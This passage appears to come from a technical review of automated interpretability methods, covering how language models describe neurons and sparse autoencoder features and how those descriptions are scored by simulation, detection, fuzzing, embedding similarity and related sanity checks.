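Wider sampling raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, a small gain compared with the differences between features, the middle half of which had fuzzing scores from about 0.68 to 0.87. A third score, which measures how similar the description's embedding is to those of the passages, was higher for descriptions based on the strongest examples. Sampling firings at random works about as well as taking equal numbers from each tenth, because a random sample already contains about as many from each.

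The average hides some large differences in both directions, as with the buffer and food features. So it seems better to have the explainer write one description from the strongest examples and another from a wide sample, then keep whichever scores higher. The test has to include weak firings, because the narrow descriptions would have looked accurate if Paulo and colleagues had scored them only on strong ones. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest examples and acknowledged that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker activations.

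### What the explainer sees

In Delphi's standard setup, the explainer gets forty passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a list after each passage gives the strength of each firing. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 instead put each token on its own line with its activation beside it. Choi and colleagues found that marking tokens within the text worked better, probably because the text stays readable. Paulo and colleagues found that adding the strengths to marked text improved results by only about 0.01.

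Forty examples were about enough, as the table shows, and moderately shorter or longer passages made no significant difference. But a 32-token passage can't show what a feature responds to if the cause is much earlier in the text, such as the language in which a conversation began. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on such features and left them for later work. Showing longer passages would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer.

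The explainer is prompted to write a short description of what the examples have in common, ignoring uninformative examples and not listing several possible interpretations. These instructions produce tidy labels, but they don't suit polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated concepts. If half the passages are about tax and half about birds, the explainer has to leave out one group or find a phrase vague enough to cover both.

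In tests by Paulo and colleagues, asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering took much longer and did not significantly improve the scores. Choi and colleagues found that it lowered scores. They suspected that it made the proposals less varied, which is a disadvantage when one generates many and keeps the best. They also found that one worked example in the prompt was better than several.

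A larger explainer helped up to a point. Llama 3.1 70B did clearly better than the 8B version, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 70B, and neither did people who wrote descriptions for 100 of the features. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with its own prompt. All the explainers also worked from the same kind of evidence, and a stronger model can't find a pattern that the forty passages don't show. Some features may have no short description. A description's score can't distinguish between these possible causes. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticizes the usual way of judging SAEs on these grounds, because it mixes up how interpretable a feature is with how well the explainer and the scorer performed.

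Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions costs $200 per million features. A few months earlier, EleutherAI had put the cost for 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for previous methods. Scoring the descriptions is more expensive. By Paulo and colleagues' figures, running the detection test on a million features with Llama 70B would cost nearly $6,000.

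That may be one reason some descriptions go into catalogues untested. The Neuronpedia page mentioned above describes its feature as "trees" and names the method and the explainer, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it shows "No Scores" for the description.

### Keeping the best of several proposals

A single description from an explainer model may be poor by chance. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce addressed this by generating many descriptions for each neuron and keeping the best. To make the descriptions differ, they varied the prompt each time, using 10 to 20 of the examples that activated the neuron most strongly and a different worked example.

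One neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how much it can matter to propose more than one description. Its strongest examples included capitalised legal text, a sentence in Russian and another in Italian. One proposal, technical or context-specific words, scored 0.04, and another, mentions of stability or reliability, scored 0.08. The winning description listed word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. With a single try, the catalogue could easily have had one of the low-scoring descriptions.

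To score a description, a simulator model reads it and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. General-purpose models were too slow for this many descriptions, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the simulator. They tested each description on 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones, none of which the explainer had seen.

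The average score of the best proposal rose with the number of proposals, following a power law with diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generate 50 proposals for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained it to write the highest-scoring proposal directly. Without this training, the model would have needed about 150 proposals to match 50 from the trained version.

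The trained explainer described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, making 25 proposals for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on descriptions from the resulting database, scored slightly higher still as an explainer, and others could run it on their own machines. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. This was about 230 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated per feature, but it covered generating and scoring 50 proposals per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions scored slightly better than a human expert's.

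The method can only select descriptions that score well on its test. Twenty of the 25 test passages came from the strongest activations, so a description as narrow as the first one for the buffer feature could easily score highest. The five random passages lower the scores of very vague descriptions, but they seldom include related text on which the unit is inactive. When people used the database, they found that some neurons with Bible-related descriptions were active on text that had nothing to do with the Bible. Choi and colleagues concluded that descriptions should also predict when a unit is inactive in related contexts.

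### Separating several meanings

If a unit fires on passages about tax and on passages about birds, even 50 proposals may not include a good one, because each has to be a single description. One remedy is to sort the passages into groups and describe each group separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also treats a neuron's strong examples as a mixture of several sets, each with its own concept, but it sorts draft descriptions instead of the passages.

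GPT-4o writes several draft descriptions from the strongest examples, keeping any pattern that seems plausible. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol". An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The system takes the most central condition of each group as a first description and revises it up to five times. In each round, the system gives GPT-4o the earlier versions with their scores, GPT-4o writes eight new ones, and the system keeps the best.

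Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and two or three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 in Llama and by up to 0.10 in the other two. In layer 18 of Gemma, for example, it rose from 0.52 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

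Both versions of the system split the drafts in the same way, so these gains show the effect of revision but not whether splitting helped. Liu and colleagues give examples but no scores to compare NeuronScope with Choi and colleagues' method, and not all the examples are convincing. For one neuron, the older method gave the description "names of particular US cities", including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, often near a mention of a university. These are college towns, so the neuron seems to have a single, fairly specific meaning. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. The third includes the other two, so they are three guesses about one meaning at different levels of generality. Counting such descriptions as separate meanings overstates how polysemantic a neuron is.

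Splitting text can also lose information. For another neuron, one of the three drafts was about calculation, with words like "Compute". It produced two of the 16 separate conditions, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. The draft may have been wrong, but the system dropped it without testing it on the neuron. Sorting the passages would at least show which ones a description fails to cover. Goodfire's study of neurons in Qwen came closer to this when it grouped a neuron's firings by the circuits that produced them.

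### Revising against counterexamples

Every step so far starts from passages where the unit fires. As with the invented feature for recordings cited as evidence, more passages of that kind can't show that a description is too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature as instructions for web development. *SAEExplainer* had a model write texts to fit that description, and the feature fired on none of them. It responded instead to code in the programming language Dart. The passages behind the label may well have been about web development, but showing that the label was too broad would have required similar text in another programming language.

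*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) systematically selects sentences that closely resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. For the recordings feature, "He bought a video game" would be a good choice. Using such sentences to score descriptions exposed biases in existing methods that easier tests had missed.

Two other changes improved the descriptions. First, each description has a structured format with separate components, so it can cover a polysemantic feature without forcing everything into one phrase. This format also makes corrections easier, since a counterexample may rule out one component but not the others. Second, the explainer revises its descriptions repeatedly in a tree-shaped search, which lets it try alternatives.

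Ma later applied the same approach to a more ambitious label, "reasoning feature", which researchers sometimes give to features that are more active when a model reasons than when it doesn't. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these features respond to words and phrases that tend to accompany reasoning. They inserted those words and phrases into other text to see whether the features would activate, and had a language model write counterexamples for the remaining candidates. They found that none of the features genuinely detected reasoning.

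## Testing a description by predicting when the unit fires

The quality of a description depends on how well a reader can use it alone to predict when the unit fires. Someone told that the invented feature responds to "recordings cited as evidence of what happened" should expect it to fire on "Footage from the car park contradicts his account" but not on "He bought a video game". To run this test on thousands of units, researchers replace the reader with a scorer, a language model that is given the description and some passages but not the real activations. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

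### Simulation

The most demanding version is the one that Choi and colleagues used, in which a simulator predicts a number for every token. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

The sums run over every token in the test passages, and ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

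Suppose the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The numerator is 63.3 and the two sums in the denominator are 51.3 and 83.3, so r is about 0.97. Missing the weak firing on the fifth token barely lowers r. A false alarm lowers it far more. If the simulator also predicts 10 on the last token, r drops to 0.56. But an overly broad description causes false alarms only if the test passages include text that it wrongly covers.

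The correlation stays the same if one multiplies all the predictions by a positive number or adds a constant to them, so the simulator doesn't need to know the unit's scale. It also rewards two different skills. Add a second passage of six tokens on which the unit never fires, and let the simulator predict 1 on every token of the first passage and 0 on every token of the second. It has not picked out a single token, yet r is 0.37. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives an exact way to separate the two skills:

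r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages. The share of the variance that lies between passages is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the predictions. In the example, all the variance in the predictions lies between passages, so the first term is zero and the second gives the whole 0.37. A description such as "news reports about crimes" could produce a positive correlation in this way for the recordings feature without identifying which words make the feature fire. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately.

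### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 both to describe and to simulate the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate prompt, it received only that description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

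Random text often contains few firings to predict, so the team also tested descriptions on a mixture of the neuron's strongest passages and random ones. This "top-and-random" mixture became standard because it produces a usable score from a few passages, but it gives the strongest firings much more weight than they have in ordinary text. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports lower scores on random text alone.

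Even so, most scores were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average of about 0.15, and Chen got 0.16 after recomputing the scores of 400 neurons. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that the predictions account for, which is about 2% at 0.15. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, and most of these were "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best were mostly in the early layers. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the subject model got larger, though large models are the ones people most want to understand.

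OpenAI improved the scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them, and asking GPT-4 to revise the description. Using a more capable model to write the descriptions also helped, although GPT-4 still did worse than people.

Another experiment changed the unit instead of the description. The team started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. Repeating these steps produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could describe and simulate a unit fairly well when the unit suited a short description, so the neurons themselves were probably a large part of the problem. However, the procedure adjusted each direction to raise its score,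 and a high score doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the direction.

A description might also help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that people couldn't follow. To check for this, Bills and colleagues asked people to compare descriptions, and found that people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argued that predicting a separate number for each token is mostly unnecessary for SAE features, which are zero on nearly every token. Predicting one typical value wherever the feature fires, and zero elsewhere, should capture most of the variance. In the six-token example, predicting 5 on both tokens where the feature fires gives a correlation of 0.81. They therefore replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions.

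Detection asks which whole passages activate the feature, and fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. Neuronpedia takes the activating passages from different levels of activation and marks random tokens in the others. The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

A scorer that accepts 8 of 10 activating passages and rejects 9 of 10 random ones scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. One that accepts everything or guesses scores 0.5. Twenty passages give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.08 in this case. With 100 passages of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.025, so a test that needs less compute per passage has an advantage because it can use more passages.

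Detection does not test whether the scorer can locate where in a passage the feature fires. If the recordings feature mostly fires in crime reports, a scorer given the description "crime reports" could do well on detection. Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that identifies the right word but omits the context. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" in legal contracts and its description is just "the word *the*". The scorer can easily tell passages with "the" marked from passages with random words marked, so the fuzzing score will be high. But nearly every passage contains "the", so the description is almost useless for detection. Using both tests helps identify which part of a description is wrong. In fuzzing, the pattern of marks can also reveal the answer without the description.

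### Embedding similarity

Embedding models usually give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. One can therefore embed the description and the test passages and check whether the activating passages are more similar to the description than the others are. The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage is more similar to the description than a randomly chosen non-activating one:

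AUROC = P(similarity of activating passage > similarity of non-activating passage)

Suppose three activating passages have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and three non-activating passages have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The activating passage has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5, as in the other two tests.

The test takes very little compute because the embedding model reads each text only once. But it measures similarity of topic better than whether a description is true of a passage. "Recordings cited as evidence" and "a recording that the court refused to admit as evidence" would probably have similar vectors, and the vectors don't show which token the unit fired on. Surprisal scoring, a related method from Paulo and colleagues, checks whether the description makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

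### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing one description per feature on 100 passages:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
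| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Embedding similarity | 4,000 | about $50, with an embedding model | |

The faster form of simulation uses the probabilities that the simulator assigns to possible activations at every position in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not offer access to those probabilities, so simulation with those models required the slower form. Simulation scores also depended more on the choice of scoring model than detection and fuzzing scores did. Claude and Llama gave similar ranges of detection and fuzzing scores for the same descriptions, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average.

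Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores agreed with simulation scores more closely than the other scores did. This makes sense because, for a sparse feature, both tests mainly measure whether the description predicts which tokens the feature fires on. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and a combination of detection and fuzzing, which used about a fifth of the tokens and a seventeenth of the running time that simulation did. That correlation is high enough for comparing large groups of descriptions, but many individual descriptions will rank quite differently on the two measures.

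To compare the scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against passages on a four-point scale. The lowest rating meant that the description was unrelated to the text, and the highest that it described the activations. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding similarity at 0.32. With 81 descriptions, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the other two is large. Fuzzing and detection, which use yes-or-no judgements and take less compute than simulation, seem to be at least as good a guide to human opinion. Embedding similarity is better suited to a first pass that finds the clearly bad descriptions.

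But the scores are less dependable for single features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features from each of two models after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean every feature kept its score, and 0 would mean the variation was pure noise. When they only reworded the descriptions, the share was over 0.8 for simulation and detection but about 0.25 for fuzzing. When they drew a different random set of activating examples, it was at most 0.35 for any test and around zero for simulation. Most of the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw were not among the best ten on another.

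The share would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to describe, since there would then be few lasting differences between them. Still, the result for fuzzing is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' comparison. A score that changes that much with wording could hardly reach a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, so fuzzing was presumably more repeatable in their setup. Averages varied much less than individual scores. On the smaller model, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four quite different bodies of text. It seems reasonable to compare large sets of descriptions by their average scores on identical passages, but not to pick the "ten most interpretable features" from one run.

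### Harder non-activating passages

In the 0.85 example, the ten non-activating passages were random. Suppose the description was "evidence about an incident", which is too broad for a feature that fires only on recordings. Random passages would rarely reveal this, as in Goodfire's test of neurons. If the ten passages were instead on a similar topic, such as witness statements and fingerprint reports, the scorer would still accept 8 of the 10 activating passages but reject only 5 of the 10 others. The score would fall to (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65.

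EleutherAI made this point in 2024, when it called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". The problem is worse in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific, because a random passage is even less likely to come close to the concept. To address this, EleutherAI tested descriptions on "neighbors", passages from similar features. Ma and colleagues' closely matched sentences serve the same purpose. The top-and-random mixture has the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the GPT-4 descriptions with the highest confidence.

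Scores on hard passages and random passages aren't comparable, so a study needs to report both, or at least how it chose the passages. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) is fairly clear about this. It had a model read a description and choose the five passages that activated the feature from a set of ten, where the other five had activated other features. The model got 85.4% right, against 50% by chance. In the reverse test, the model saw a feature's passages and chose the right description from ten, with 79.9% accuracy against 10% by chance. The reverse test helps catch vague descriptions, because a description that fits many features is hard to match to the right one. But if the nine alternatives are about unrelated subjects, the test is much easier than choosing between similar descriptions such as "recordings cited as evidence" and "evidence about an incident".

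On hard passages, a description can also lose marks for a fault in the feature. Suppose the recordings feature doesn't fire on a passage about dashboard-camera footage in a trial. A scorer with the right description would predict that the feature fires, and the test would count this as a mistake.

### Sensitivity

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) directly measured this fault in features. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature fires on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new texts on which the feature fires.

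The model that wrote the texts was given the excerpts but no description, because if text written from a description fails to activate a feature, the problem could be in either the description or the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well on sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the usual readability score. Of 1,347 features with readability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were similar to the features' real examples, annotators compared the two for 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the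 real examples, close to the 83% for genuine activating text, and only one unrelated.

A detection test would seldom reveal that a feature fails to fire on some passages that fit its description. The passages that activate the feature do fit, and a random sample is unlikely to contain the ones that fit but don't activate it. If a feature for harmful requests misses half of them, an accurate description of the passages that activate it could still mislead someone who relied on the feature to detect such requests.

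Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they tried, even Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is one known cause. These figures cover only fairly common features that still fire when the passage is cut to about twenty tokens. Only about a fifth of the features sampled from the million-feature SAE met these criteria, so the results may not hold for rare features or those that depend on longer contexts.

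### Separate measures for separate faults

A description could score 0.7 because it is too broad, because it is too narrow, or because it describes only one of the unit's two meanings well. Each problem needs a different fix, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four. Three concern when the unit fires, and the fourth, faithfulness, concerns the effect of steering it.

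Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes passages from the description, and the test compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. The score is

G = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

where a_c is the activation on a passage that contains the concept and a_n is the activation on one that doesn't. This is the AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that signal a concept with low activations.

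Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural passages only. A model rates passages from different levels of activation according to whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the test drops the partial cases. Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept alone. It is the average precision:

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

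To compute it, we go through the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. After j passages, the precision p_j is the share of those passages that contain the concept, and the recall r_j is the share of all passages containing the concept that we have found so far.

Purity needs its own formula because G can be high even when the unit fires hardest on passages without the concept. Suppose 10 passages contain the concept, 1,000 do not, and the unit fires hardest on 10 of the 1,000 because it has a second meaning. Each concept passage still ranks above 990 of the 1,000 others, so G is 0.98. But the top ten passages all lack the concept, and the average precision is only 0.33. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same contrast when it tried 18 measures on two basic checks, one with missing labels and one with extra labels. AUROC failed, and so did looking only at highly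 activating inputs. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, passed. Correlation also passed, but top-and-random sampling failed, so the problem with the usual simulation score is how the passages are chosen, not the formula.

The measures distinguish faults that a single score would mix up. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because passages with the expression contain the word "belt", but clarity was low because text about ordinary belts doesn't activate the feature. For another feature, the description was right about the main concept and only purity was low, which indicated that the feature had a second meaning.

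A description that is too narrow can still score very well on clarity. If someone described the recordings feature as "security-camera footage cited as evidence", every new passage written from that description might activate the feature, even though the description leaves out phone calls and cockpit audio. EleutherAI noted this risk for any test based on writing new text. Detection would catch the omission if its examples included passages that activate the feature at all strengths, so the two tests complement each other.

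Puri and colleagues applied the measures to the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected for high simulation scores. Many had low purity. Even the top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. New descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. Selecting for simulation score had probably improved what that score measures and made other qualities worse.

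They also compared neurons in Gemma-2-2B with SAE features from the same layer, using their own descriptions for both. The features scored higher on purity (0.69 against 0.61) and slightly higher on responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74), but lower on clarity (0.57 against 0.67). This suggests that features are more specific than neurons and harder to describe precisely enough to activate. Increasing the SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered clarity further, to 0.46. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29, so better descriptions raised clarity at both sizes but did not remove the effect of size.

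## Checking that a high score reflects the description

A high score is possible even if the scorer didn't use the description or the description doesn't name anything the subject model learned, though people usually assume otherwise. Researchers check for both problems by removing something that should affect the score, such as the subject model's training or the description itself, and seeing whether the score falls.

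### Subject models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE's features can be described even when the transformer it was trained on has learned nothing about language. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions of it. The first version was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

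They also included a case where descriptions were bound to fail. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input carried no information about the text.

Llama 3.1 70B was used both to describe 100 features from each SAE and to run the fuzzing test on those descriptions. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the features from random input scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

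A random network can have describable features because it keeps much of the structure of its input. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an SAE can find them as easily as before. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments in which this structure also seemed to survive a small random MLP, but they leave open how far it explains the results for whole transformers.

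One feature of an untrained model fired on the word "papers", and its description named that word. A scorer can use that description to predict when the feature fires, so the high score is justified, but it is not evidence that training produced the feature.

What did separate the models was how many different tokens a feature fires on. Let p_i be the share of a feature's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token i. The entropy of these shares is

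H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

with the logarithm here to base 2. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Features of the random models also tended to score worse the more tokens they fired on. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, so a high score for one of those is much better evidence of learning than the same score for a single-word feature.

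Heap and colleagues used one family of models, one collection of text and one explainer. They claim only that the average score doesn't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained subject model but limited what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed the directions in the SAE's decoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they gave the encoder, which determines when features fire, fixed random weights, so training could adjust only the decoder and the firing thresholds.

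For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and then used each feature's description to judge whether each of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, and the other half were random. Average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE can't have found the model's real features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given direction lies within the permitted distance of any of 73,728 random starting points is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. If an SAE that can't find the real features scores almost as well as an ordinary one, a good score doesn't prove that the ordinary one has found them.

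The calculation is right, but the limit leaves more room than it seems to. A direction d at a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r. In so many dimensions, a real feature will be almost perpendicular to r, so training can choose u to lie nearly along it. The resulting d has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the real feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore be strongly related to a real feature without matching it.

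The encoder was also trained, and these descriptions are about the encoder because they state when a feature fires. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score did drop when the firing patterns were random. The score did not detect random decoder directions, but a test of when a feature fires never uses those directions. This is still a warning for anyone who plans to steer a model along a direction because its description scored well.

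The ordinary SAEs were also better on most other measures. They reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons with the restricted SAEs, and their single features predicted labelled concepts significantly better in 21 of 30. The description scores come from a single run, so it's hard to say whether the 0.02 difference is meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

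Their experiment on artificial data is perhaps more worrying for anyone building a catalogue. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Scoring descriptions one at a time can't reveal this problem, because a feature that the SAE missed has no description to score.

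### Settings that move the score

Researchers often use average scores to decide which SAE design is more interpretable. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features and found that individual scores depend heavily on the choice of test passages. They also varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, the wording of the description and the SAE design, and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each. The table gives the percentages for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model.

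| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
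| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to about 100 without including differences between features, so the figures are shares of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in the scores. They are approximate because the experiments only partly overlapped.

The design of the SAE accounted for 3% or less of the variance in every row but one. This doesn't prove that the scores are bad at comparing designs, because even a perfect test would give a share close to zero if the three designs in the study produce equally describable features. Some of the variance from the corpus may also reflect real differences, since a feature can behave differently in program code and in an encyclopedia.

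But that is a poor explanation for changes between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict. The draw of examples shouldn't matter at all, but it was the largest source of variance for simulation and purity. Comparisons between SAE designs were also inconsistent. On Pythia, the standard SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two were level on fuzzing. Someone who had used only one of these scores, on one corpus and one draw, could have concluded either that the standard SAE was better or that the two were level.

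Averages over many features are usually steadier, but not always. Across five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, while the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Random choices made for each feature should largely cancel out over more than 200 features, so something that affected all the features in a draw had probably changed too. The simulation prompt in this study asked for one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation used far fewer points than usual. These figures may therefore exaggerate how unstable ordinary simulation scores are.

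Comparing the descriptions doesn't expose the problem. For one feature, the five draws led to nearly identical descriptions whose simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73, while their detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws before interpreting any difference. They suggest treating a score as unreliable if less than half of its variance comes from lasting differences between features, or if the overlap between the top features of two draws is less than twice what chance would give. Their results cover one scorer and one layer of each model.

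### Test passages that give away the answer

In the fuzzing test, a non-activating passage has no firings to mark, so the software has to mark other tokens instead. Chen found that Neuronpedia's software chooses these tokens in a way that makes the non-activating passages easy to recognise.

Suppose a feature has activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1 on four tokens of a passage and zero on the rest. The software marks tokens with at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum activation, so it marks two. In each non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as have nonzero activation in the average activating passage, rounded up. If all the activating passages were like this one, each non-activating passage would get four marks. One could then answer every question correctly by accepting the passages with two marks, without reading the description or the text.

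Chen examined 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that rejects any passage with exactly the number of marks given to non-activating passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

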